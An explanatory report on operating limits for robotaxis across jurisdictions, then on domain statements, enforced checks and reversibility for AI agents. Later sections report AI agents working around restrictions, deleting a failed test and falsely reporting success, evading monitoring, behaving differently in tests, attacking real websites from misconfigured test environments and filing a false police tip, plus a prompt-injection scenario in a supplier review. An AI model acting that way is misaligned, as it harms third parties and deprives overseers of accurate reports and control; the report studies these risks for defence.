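The DMV can now tighten a permit more flexibly than before. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Two months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The 2026 rules set out what the DMV can do between requesting a change and suspending a permit. It can reduce the number of vehicles, limit the area, types of road, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a person on board. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. The company can then get a hearing within 21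 days of requesting one, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem.

The DMV may also immediately suspend any vehicle under an open federal recall of its automated driving system. When a recall covers a whole fleet, as Waymo's tend to, the DMV can in effect stop the service.

California sets some limits itself rather than leaving them to the company. Heavy driverless lorries may not use local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route to places such as depots and charging stations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says this rule is meant to avoid unnecessary detours through residential areas. Since July 2026, makers of smaller driverless vehicles have also had to certify that they can respond to an emergency geofence. When an official such as a fire chief sends the boundary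 of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A taxi travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 km in that time, so the first few vehicles may still enter the area.

### Approving places in Germany and Britain

Approval under the UN rules applies to a vehicle, and it is not clear that it also covers the place where the vehicle drives. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed UN guidance on new areas would require a company to amend its safety case before moving to a city with different traffic laws or behaviour, but a move to a similar city might not change the operational design domain.

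Germany approves the vehicle and its operating area separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for EU type-approval of fully automated vehicles, but member states still control how these vehicles circulate. Under a German law of 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle. The prospective operator then applies for approval of a defined operating area, usually to an authority chosen by the federal state, which consults the affected municipalities. In Northgate's case, federal engineers would judge whether the taxi can detect a cyclist in the rain, and local officials would judge whether a particular junction, with its tram line and school, is a suitable place to rely on that ability.

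Local officials may also know which junctions the city is about to rebuild, so the German scheme comes closest to linking the approval of automated drivers to the design of the roads they use. The scheme may also be slow. Four years after the law passed, automated taxis and shuttles on German streets still carried safety staff, though that could reflect the state of European technology as much as the approval process.

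Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a single decision covers both the vehicle and where it may drive itself. The transport secretary authorises a vehicle to drive itself only in stated locations and circumstances, if it can do so safely and legally there, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Mondaq's *Exploring regulatory pathways toward the safe adoption of autonomous vehicles* contrasts this single national approach with the divided powers of the United States and Canada. But a service that resembles a taxi can get a passenger permit under the Act only with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives British councils a power to refuse that Californian cities lack. The government plans to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

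### China and US federal law

China published GB 44721, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes to reach a minimal risk condition, which should mean fewer cars stopped in fast traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

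Chinese authorities also set limits directly. The ministry permits of December 2025 specified the expressways and the maximum speed for each car, and city governments decide which streets to open to driverless vehicles. China's system resembles ordinary speed limits more closely than the other systems compared here.

US federal law is at the other extreme. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves an operational design domain. But a manufacturer needs an exemption for a vehicle that cannot meet those standards, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, and NHTSA can attach conditions to the exemption.

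According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the United States supported the UN rules and is expected under the 1998 agreement to start incorporating all or part of them or explain why it cannot. So far the agency is working on voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on work zones and safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. It also wants to extend its crash-reporting requirement in modified form, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Its main power over a vehicle already on the road is the recall, which requires a safety defect or a breach of a standard. States can do more. In Texas, for example, a 2025 law requires authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and lets the state restrict or suspend it.

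| Rules | Who proposes the limits | Who approves them | Who can tighten them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer | National approval authority, by assessing the safety case | The approval authority, by withdrawing approval; otherwise national law |
| California | Company | DMV | DMV, by area, road type, weather, hours or fleet size |
| Germany | Manufacturer for the vehicle, operator for the area | Federal authority for the vehicle, usually a state authority for the area | Each authority, for its own approval |
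| Britain | Company | Transport secretary, with local consent for taxi-like services | Transport secretary |
| China | Company, within limits set by government | Industry ministry for cars, cities for streets | The same bodies |
| US federal law | Company | Nobody | NHTSA, through a recall |

### Should developers propose their own limits?

Public authorities sometimes base speed limits on how people already drive. American engineers have traditionally measured traffic speeds on a road and set the limit near the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, so the limit can rise if drivers speed up. Vision Zero rejects this approach because the speed at which a person can survive a crash doesn't depend on how fast others like to drive.

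The main argument for letting developers set the limits is that they know their own systems best. Only the company has measured how far its lidar reaches in drizzle, and its software may change every few weeks. If an official wrote a rainfall limit for every model, some of the limits would be wrong and they would soon be out of date. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN draft expects. Carmakers have an interest in saying this, but they are probably right about most countries.

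The Alliance adds that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define their domains precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate. This is true only if someone requires evidence for each condition. California requires the same minimum test mileage for a domain limited to one suburb in dry weather as for one covering every road in the Bay Area in "all rain, fog, and other conditions", a phrase from Waymo's approved domain.

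But a company earns money by widening its domain, and people outside the vehicle bear part of the risk. In 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, which was very unlikely if it operated only at night in one city. That does not prove that haste caused any particular crash. Waymo's freeway record is better evidence, because it shows that a company can take safety seriously and still be too confident in its own remedy. Waymo voluntarily withdrew its cars and returned them only when it judged its remedy good enough, but they kept entering closed lanes until the state stepped in.

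However, an outside authority depends on what the company tells it. According to the DMV, the video Cruise first showed it of the October 2023 crash ended before the robotaxi dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Its own lawyers later found that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the playback and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October, 11 days after the crash.

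Limits set from outside the company can also do harm by keeping a good automated driver off the road. At Waymo's published rates, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a slow approval meant that humans drove 10 million miles that Waymo's cars would have driven, there would be about 31 more injury crashes, assuming that the rates held in the new area. That assumption is weakest on roads and in weather where the cars have no record, which is also where an approval matters most.

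Companies and authorities know different things, which suggests dividing the limits between them. The developer should propose and prove the limit on rain, because it depends on the car's sensors. A road authority can work out a maximum speed outside a school without seeing any software, because that limit depends on how hard an impact a child can withstand. California's 2026 rules impose this second kind of limit on lorries, which must mostly keep off slow local roads whatever their makers can demonstrate. For ordinary cars, the state lets the company choose the top speed and requires a new application for a higher one only if the increase exceeds 15 mph.

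## What would a defined operating domain for an AI agent contain?

A robotaxi company must file a description of the conditions its cars can handle before it can carry passengers in California, but a bank that deploys an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little step-by-step human direction) has no equivalent form to file. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the benchmarking group MLCommons, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report that no published standard specifies how to state an agent's permitted actions, autonomy and containment so that others can test the statement. Their draft is one of several attempts to adapt the operational design domain from vehicles to AI agents.

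### Domains for risk assessment and for action

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposed an operating domain for AI systems in general. Her main reason was that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess all its risks at once. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She also objected that AI developers often call a system safe if it does what they intended, although a system can meet its specification and still hurt people.

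Her domain has five categories:

1. **Application:** the field of use, such as health, law or transport.
2. **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people who label training data and those whom the data describes.
3. **Vector:** the part of the system where harm could arise, such as the training data, the source code or the interface.
4. **Protected characteristics:** age, race, disability and similar attributes.
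5. **Assets:** money, data, computing power and other things the organisation could lose.

An assessor works through combinations of these and records the hazards. One of Khlaaf's entries describes a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is a patient whose skin is not white, and the likely harm is a missed cancer.

The categories help an assessor work out who could get hurt, but they don't limit what the system may do. Such limits matter more for an agent that can send money or delete files than for a classifier, which only gives an answer. Hsu and colleagues therefore describe an agent on four axes: its autonomy, its operational design domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They adapt the autonomy tiers from SAE's levels, and their operational design domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction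 and consequences of failure.

They sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard each is to undo. Reading a file changes nothing, and a person can throw away a draft. A message to a customer is hard to take back, and a wire transfer is irreversible. The classes at the far end cover actions that increase what the agent can do, such as changing its own permissions or creating other agents.

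One of their sample statements allows a coding agent to read code, run tests and propose changes, but not to merge those changes, deploy software, alter access controls or read secrets. The statement expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially.

### A care robot and three layers of checks

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain mathematically, much as Shakeri does for vehicles. The domain is a certified subset, $W_{\text{ODD}} \subseteq W$, of the set $W$ of all world states that the agent could reach. A state includes the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, the time, and occupancy. For agents that work inside institutions, the paper adds to the state who has authorised what and social rules such as privacy.

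One example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. A language model turns this request into a plan, which then goes through three layers of checks.

The *user layer* compares the plan with the instruction and the home's policies. It would reject a plan that left out the water or entered a room during rest hours. The *operational layer* checks whether current conditions are inside the domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because the room is closed for a clinical procedure. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the domain, as long as the robot stays below a set speed. The *functional layer* controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm that hands over the water. In Room 18 somebody has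 moved the furniture, so this layer reports the problem to the layers above and the robot gets a new plan.

Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with a certain probability if its assumption is true. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The functional layer guarantees no collisions only if the robot is inside its domain and below the permitted speed. If the operational layer's assessment of the corridor is wrong, that guarantee no longer holds, however good the motion control is. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check cannot replace the three because the necessary information arrives at different times; for example, someone checking the plan beforehand cannot know that the furniture in Room 18 has moved.

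The probability that all three guarantees hold is

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|O,U}$$

where $p_U$ is the probability for the user layer, $p_{O|U}$ is the probability for the operational layer given that the user layer has succeeded, and $p_{F|O,U}$ is the probability for the functional layer given that both have. As with the three parts of a vehicle's response to an ODD exit, 99 percent for each gives only about 97 percent overall.

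The paper argues for a design but reports no experiment showing that it works. It concedes that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for language-model agents, partly because the same instruction can produce different plans. A developer who replaces the model has to estimate them again. If several layers use the same model, they may also fail together.

### Testing a domain in the right proportions

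A list of permitted conditions doesn't include how often each one occurs, which affects any test result expressed as a percentage. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes assigning probabilities to the conditions and drawing test cases accordingly. He applies this to automatic trains, but begins with software that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, so its measured accuracy is 94 percent on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 percent if those numbers are reversed. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

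Suppose a purchasing agent handles 99 percent of ordinary orders correctly but only half of malicious web pages. It scores 94 percent if one test in ten uses a malicious page, and almost 99 percent if one in 1,000 does. The second figure may be closer to performance in daily use, but it barely reflects the agent's failures on malicious pages, which matter most.

Wiesbrock deals with a similar problem in a system that detects people on railway tracks. The system could meet an average target while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, so he would require it to meet the target for each group. For the purchasing agent, that would mean a separate target for malicious pages.

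Such tests need many cases. By Wiesbrock's formula, a tester who accepts a 5 percent chance of each kind of wrong verdict needs about 3,100 tests to show that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent meets a limit of 1 percent.

### Counterparts of the vehicle's limits

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) compares company software directly with vehicles. The conditions under which a policy is valid correspond to the vehicle's domain, and returning to a stable state corresponds to the minimal risk condition. The table adds more pairs. No source makes the comparisons marked "inference" in the last column, although Hsu and colleagues list many of the controls.

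| Automated vehicle | AI agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Autonomy tier | Hsu and colleagues |
| Operational design domain | Use case, data, customers and jurisdiction | Hsu and colleagues |
| Detecting an ODD exit | Recognising a request or resource outside the domain, then halting, refusing or asking | Hsu and colleagues |
| Minimal risk condition | A safe way to stop mid-task, such as a return to a stable state | *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* |
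| Mapped area | Permitted tools, sites and data | Inference |
| Speed cap | Limits on spending, rate and irreversible actions | Inference |
| Weather limits | Permitted kinds of input, such as file types, languages and trusted senders | Inference |
| New approval for a wider domain | New tests after a change of model, tools or permitted actions | Inference |

A spending limit, like a speed cap, reduces the severity of mistakes that nobody foresaw. A limit on each purchase is not enough, because an agent that may spend $500 per order and places one order a minute can spend $30,000 in an hour. The most it can lose is the limit per order, times the number of orders per hour, times the hours until somebody notices. A daily limit on total spending caps each day's loss even when nobody is watching.

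The minimal risk condition is the hardest part to copy, because stopping can leave an agent's task half done, as when a payroll program halts after paying only half the staff. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a fuller remedy, *rollback*, in which the agent returns to an earlier checkpoint and the system compensates for the steps already taken, such as by cancelling an order. This works only if someone has built a way to reverse each step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo effects in the outside world, such as a payment.

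### A purchasing agent with a written domain

Suppose the invented Northgate taxi company uses an agent to buy spare parts. Its domain statement might read as follows.

- **Mode:** restrictive.
- **Task:** include only parts that the depot's stock system has requested.
- **Tools, sites and data:** include the stock list, six named suppliers' catalogues and an ordering tool. Exclude passenger records, email and all other websites.
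- **Inputs:** include part numbers, prices, availability and delivery dates. Exclude instructions that appear on web pages.
- **Actions:** include comparing prices and placing orders that the company can cancel within 24 hours. Exclude adding suppliers, changing the delivery address and creating other agents.
- **Limits:** $500 an order, $2,000 a day, and no price more than 20 percent above the last one paid.
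- **Safe stop:** place no more orders, cancel any that are useless on their own, list what has gone through and notify a named employee.

The ordering and browsing tools enforce most of these limits. The model that chooses what to buy cannot change them.

In an ordinary order, the stock system requests four tyres, and the agent finds them at a listed supplier for $110 each. The ordering tool checks the supplier, part, price, address and daily total, then pays the $440. It could pay with a credential like the one in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which works only within the limits of the approved purchase, so a thief who copied it could not spend it elsewhere. If the stock count was wrong, the agent has bought tyres that nobody needs without leaving its domain. The company has 24 hours to cancel and can lose at most $440.

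**An unlisted supplier.** The next request is also for four tyres, but the listed suppliers have only two. The agent orders those, then follows a link to a seventh company that offers the rest. The browsing tool blocks the page and returns the reason. The agent then makes its safe stop, keeping the first two tyres because a mechanic can fit them as a pair. An employee can buy the others or have the new supplier checked and added to the list.

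ChatGPT's desktop app has a looser version of this rule. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting. Asking protects the company only if the employee looks at the request. Hsu and colleagues propose judging an agent's autonomy by its approval log, so an agent whose reviewers accept everything by reflex would count as more autonomous than its settings indicate. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, Hsu and colleagues propose adding harmless but wrong requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

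Suppose someone hides instructions in a customer review on a listed supplier's site, telling any agent that reads the page to order gift cards for a new address and paste in the taxi company's passenger records. The list of sites gives no protection because this site is on it. If the browsing tool passes on only part numbers, prices, availability and dates, the model never receives the instructions, but if the tool passes on the whole page, the model may follow them.

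Even then, most of the attack fails. The stock system has not requested gift cards, and the agent cannot change the address or access passenger records. But the hidden text could still lead the agent to choose this supplier at the highest permitted price. If the agent spends $2,000 a day at a 20 percent markup, the company overpays by about $333 a day. Without the price rule, the company could lose most of the $2,000. The agent could also reveal the depot's stock levels by typing them into the supplier's search box, which the statement fails to restrict.

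### Evidence on rules enforced by software

Developers often put an agent's rules in its prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. Whether the agent follows them then depends on the model, just as following the road limits in Autopilot's manual depended on the driver. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative they call *symbolic guardrails*, which are ordinary program checks that reject forbidden actions. For example, a check can reject a cancellation unless the ticket belongs to the customer requesting it.

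They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61 percent stated no rules for the agent, and 24 percent gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had rules that somebody could verify. The five whose rules applied to every task were all for agents with a narrow job, which suggests that a narrow domain makes rules easier to write.

The researchers then examined the rules for an airline booking agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Programs could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, and 88 of those needed only simple checks.

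Finally, they ran the agents with and without the checks. Both versions had the full rules in their prompts.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
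| Medical, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical with hostile users, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule, which was certain in advance because the checks reject every action that would break one. Task completion also rose in all four comparisons, although the two airline gains were small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues think the agents benefited because each rejection came with a reason, so they could try something else.

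The medical test also provides some evidence on narrow tools. In one version, the agent could send general web requests to the records system. In another, it had eight tools, each for a specific kind of request. Without checks, the agent broke rules in 23 percent of runs with the specific tools, compared with 39 percent with general requests, but completion also fell from 64 to 59 percent. Adding the checks to the specific tools raised completion to 67 percent, which is not clearly different from 64. Narrowing the tools may therefore have slightly reduced completion, a loss the checks then reversed.

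These results cover only the rules that a program can check. The other 33 rules included requirements not to invent information and to keep a neutral tone. Language models played the users and wrote the medical rules. The researchers left out ten enforceable medical rules because they lacked the expertise to fill in details such as dosage units. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models by late 2026. GPT-5 broke fewer rules unaided than GPT-4o, and newer models probably break fewer still, but a company that must prevent every forbidden payment would still want the check.

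### Limits in current products

Agents sold to the public have some of these limits, but their domains are far looser than the purchasing agent's. *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, from Anthropic, describes an agent that works in the user's browser, cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, and asks before opening financial ones. This domain is permissive, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in the blocked categories.

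In the side panel's default mode, Claude screens its own actions and pauses only for some of them. A driving system that monitors its own domain has the same weakness. As a second defence, Anthropic uses separate classifiers to look for hidden instructions in incoming content and to check each action before it runs, but it warns that some risk of attack remains.

OpenAI has expanded the kinds of task ChatGPT can do with its cloud browser, which runs on remote computers. In an earlier version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. OpenAI's later guidance includes a secure way to sign in. Website owners can block the browser, but Californian cities have no such power over robotaxis.

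Permission to visit a site is separate from permission to act there. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that, by default, the cloud browser asks before using any website. Users can loosen this setting or keep their own lists of allowed and blocked sites, but consequential actions still need separate confirmation. For the desktop app, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists purchases and sharing personal information as examples of such actions.

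According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build on OpenAI's platform must by default get a person's approval before taking any action that changes data. The agent's author can change this default, so an organisation that wants a firm limit would have to enforce it somewhere the author cannot change it, such as in the accounting system's permissions.

When an agent stops mid-task, it usually waits. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a task that reaches an action needing approval pauses until the user reviews the action. Pausing does not by itself reverse the steps already taken.

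Spending limits mostly protect against a large bill for using the AI. OpenAI lets administrators set monthly limits for each user and for a whole workspace, but these cap what the organisation pays for ChatGPT, not what an agent spends in a shop. The media-generation company fal asks for confirmation before an agent starts a run whose projected cost would exceed the user's cap, if confirmation is on for that type of media. But under fal's *Spending caps*, a run with an unknown cost starts without confirmation. A restrictive domain would treat an unknown cost as over the limit and require confirmation.

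## Where does the comparison between vehicles and AI agents fail?

Northgate's purchasing agent may spend at most $2,000 a day, and its taxis may drive at up to 50 km/h. Both limits reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. But anyone who doubts the taxis' limit can look up how often an impact at 50 km/h seriously injures a pedestrian, while no comparable data exist for most of what an agent can do wrong.

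### Harm without a common measure

Impact speed predicts how badly a crash will hurt a pedestrian, but no single quantity predicts the harm from an AI agent's mistakes, which can cost money, expose private records, mislead officials or damage computer systems.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, so it did almost no damage. If a detective had followed it up, it could have hurt an innocent person or a grieving family. It is hard to say whether that risk is better or worse than losing $2,000.

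Existing classifications don't settle such comparisons. The monitor behind OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) labels a case an "incident" if it caused harm and a "hazard" if it only could have. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) uses several ethical theories to rank harms by how irreversible they are, with environmental damage first. A ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another. The injury scale used for crashes is also a ranking, but researchers can relate it to speed.

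Without a common measure, designers can still cap amounts and favour reversible actions. Vision Zero similarly concentrates on injuries from which the victim does not recover. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and applies the classes to 536 software tools for jobs such as editing files, browsing and taking payments.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule | Tools |
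|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can put everything back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| Compensable | A further step makes up for the action at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
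| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57 percent are in the irreversible class. A pre-approved budget, the scheme's nearest equivalent to a speed cap, fits only 18 of them. The labels are drafts and are probably too lenient. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI model's help, he agreed with the draft on 75 and put 67 in a more serious class.

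An undo command may also reverse less than it appears to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file does not retract a published release, and that cancelling an action does not remove data that somebody has already copied. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own memory, which its operator can always roll back, from the outside world, which is only partly reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of anything an agent is about to overwrite or delete, but acknowledges that this is not guaranteed to reverse actions such as sending an email, for which it recommends human approval.

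Undoing an agent's mistake can even cause a new one. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring the saved copy of a file erased another person's later edits in all eight tests that included such edits. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved later edits if they were in a different paragraph. When both changes were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

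Reversibility is therefore only a partial substitute for a measure of severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. A company can refund a wrongly cancelled hotel booking, but the refund doesn't undo the night the guest spent without a room. Conversely, a harmless greeting on a public forum is irreversible once people have read it.

### Errors that change with each release

Human drivers speed, misjudge gaps and fall asleep in much the same way from one decade to the next, so Mueller and her co-authors could use crashes from 2005 to 2007 to discuss the cars of 2020. Road engineers have had generations to learn where these errors happen. But an AI agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, and each replacement can remove old errors and introduce new ones.

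An agent may change even without a new release. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory is not the same system from one week to the next. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Two of these assumptions are that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence stays valid.

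Researchers have started to catalogue agents' errors. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Severe cases of misrepresenting success occurred in about 2 percent of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2 percent. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. At those rates, 500 sessions a day would produce about ten severe cases of each kind. The rates may not hold for later agents.

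Tests are an even less reliable guide than records of real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The models' better results in real use are reassuring, but a test is a poor basis for predicting particular errors if its results depend on what the model infers about its purpose.

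A limit on consequences avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require a prediction. Like pasteurisation in Haddon's example, the purchasing agent's daily limit works whether the agent misreads a price, follows a hidden instruction or makes an error that no earlier model made. Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about how an agent will behave. They think mature methods could support narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission or constraints that software enforces while the agent runs. Where evidence is missing, they want somebody to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and define when approval expires.

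Even these limits need revision as models improve. Engineers test a roadside barrier with vehicles of a particular weight and speed, and a barrier that stops a car may not stop a lorry. Similarly, permissions that were harmless for a weak agent may let a stronger one do damage, perhaps by combining permitted actions in ways nobody considered. The daily spending limit needs less revision, because $2,000 buys the same amount whichever model spends it.

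### Working around a restriction

An automated taxi leaves its domain because conditions change or its software makes a mistake. It doesn't look for a way past the geofence when a passenger's destination is outside it. An AI agent may try to get around a restriction because it can treat the restriction as another obstacle to completing its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases of this kind. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. The Philadelphia tip was one of the cases. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls a form of "persistence".

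Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report does not state how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. Detection was slow. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip Claude sent in July until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

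Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch the behaviour. According to Rijo, the tools blocked every case in the report, but this is a weak test because the engineers already knew about those cases. Waymo's June remedy for work zones was likewise based on incidents the company had studied.

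In this respect an agent is more like a human driver than an automated vehicle. People drive around lowered barriers at railway crossings and speed up between speed cameras. Vision Zero's third clause makes designers responsible for dealing with such behaviour. Safe road design may therefore be a better model for agents than operational design domains, because a vehicle's own software usually enforces its domain.

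The important limits on an AI agent should be outside it, as a crash barrier is outside the driver. A sentence in the agent's instructions is closer to a road sign. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, in incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The limit existed only in what the models had been told. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic adds that the models stuck to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing them to carry out a cyberattack.

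Actual barriers worked better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its own sandbox, the walled-off environment in which it runs tests, although models did exploit places where people had set up the sandbox wrongly. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is useful as a second defence, but because it can miss an attempt, it is less reliable than leaving out the network connection altogether.

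A barrier for agents has to be more complete than one for cars. Drivers who lose control hit a barrier at roughly random points, so a barrier with gaps along 1 percent of its length still stops about 99 percent of them. An agent may try repeatedly to get past. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of finding a gap, 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Ending the task after the first blocked attempt therefore protects more than the block alone, but it also abandons some tasks that the agent could have finished legitimately.

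### Actions that spread and copies that fail alike

An AI agent's mistake on a network can spread much farther than the damage from a car crash, which is over in seconds and does most of its harm within a few car lengths. Once an agent has published a file, anyone can copy it, and other software may act on it automatically. Agents also delegate work to each other, and Richard and colleagues note that this shortens the time between a failure and its consequences.

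A single setting can also expose several agents to the same danger. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the July incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left a test environment connected to the internet. Models tested there gained access to outside organisations' systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic eventually identified four models that had reached the internet, all in tests built by the same partner. It also reports that one of these models attacked a single company's website in four separate runs.

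Automated vehicles share part of this weakness. A power cut stranded Waymo's cars across San Francisco, for example, but a stranded car doesn't copy itself or recruit others. Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a single instance of Claude, with no attempt to coordinate. But Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to break into various websites, some run by the Australian government.

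Copies of an AI agent can all fail at once even when they don't cooperate. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a bad payment each day. If their errors are independent, they make an average of one bad payment a day, and more than five only about once in 1,700 days. If they all make the same error in response to the same web page, there may be no bad payments for 999 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but with a limit of $2,000 per agent, the loss on that day could reach $2 million.

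The owner can contain this by setting a spending limit for all the agents together and by giving a new model to a few of them before the rest. Stopping information from spreading needs a different barrier. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that applies once an agent has read data during a session. The rule treats any later action that could send data outside as irreversible, so the action needs approval unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded sessions of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including some in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks. The rule would have paused it in all 29, while a simpler rule that let the agent read freely and asked for approval before changes would have paused it in 18.

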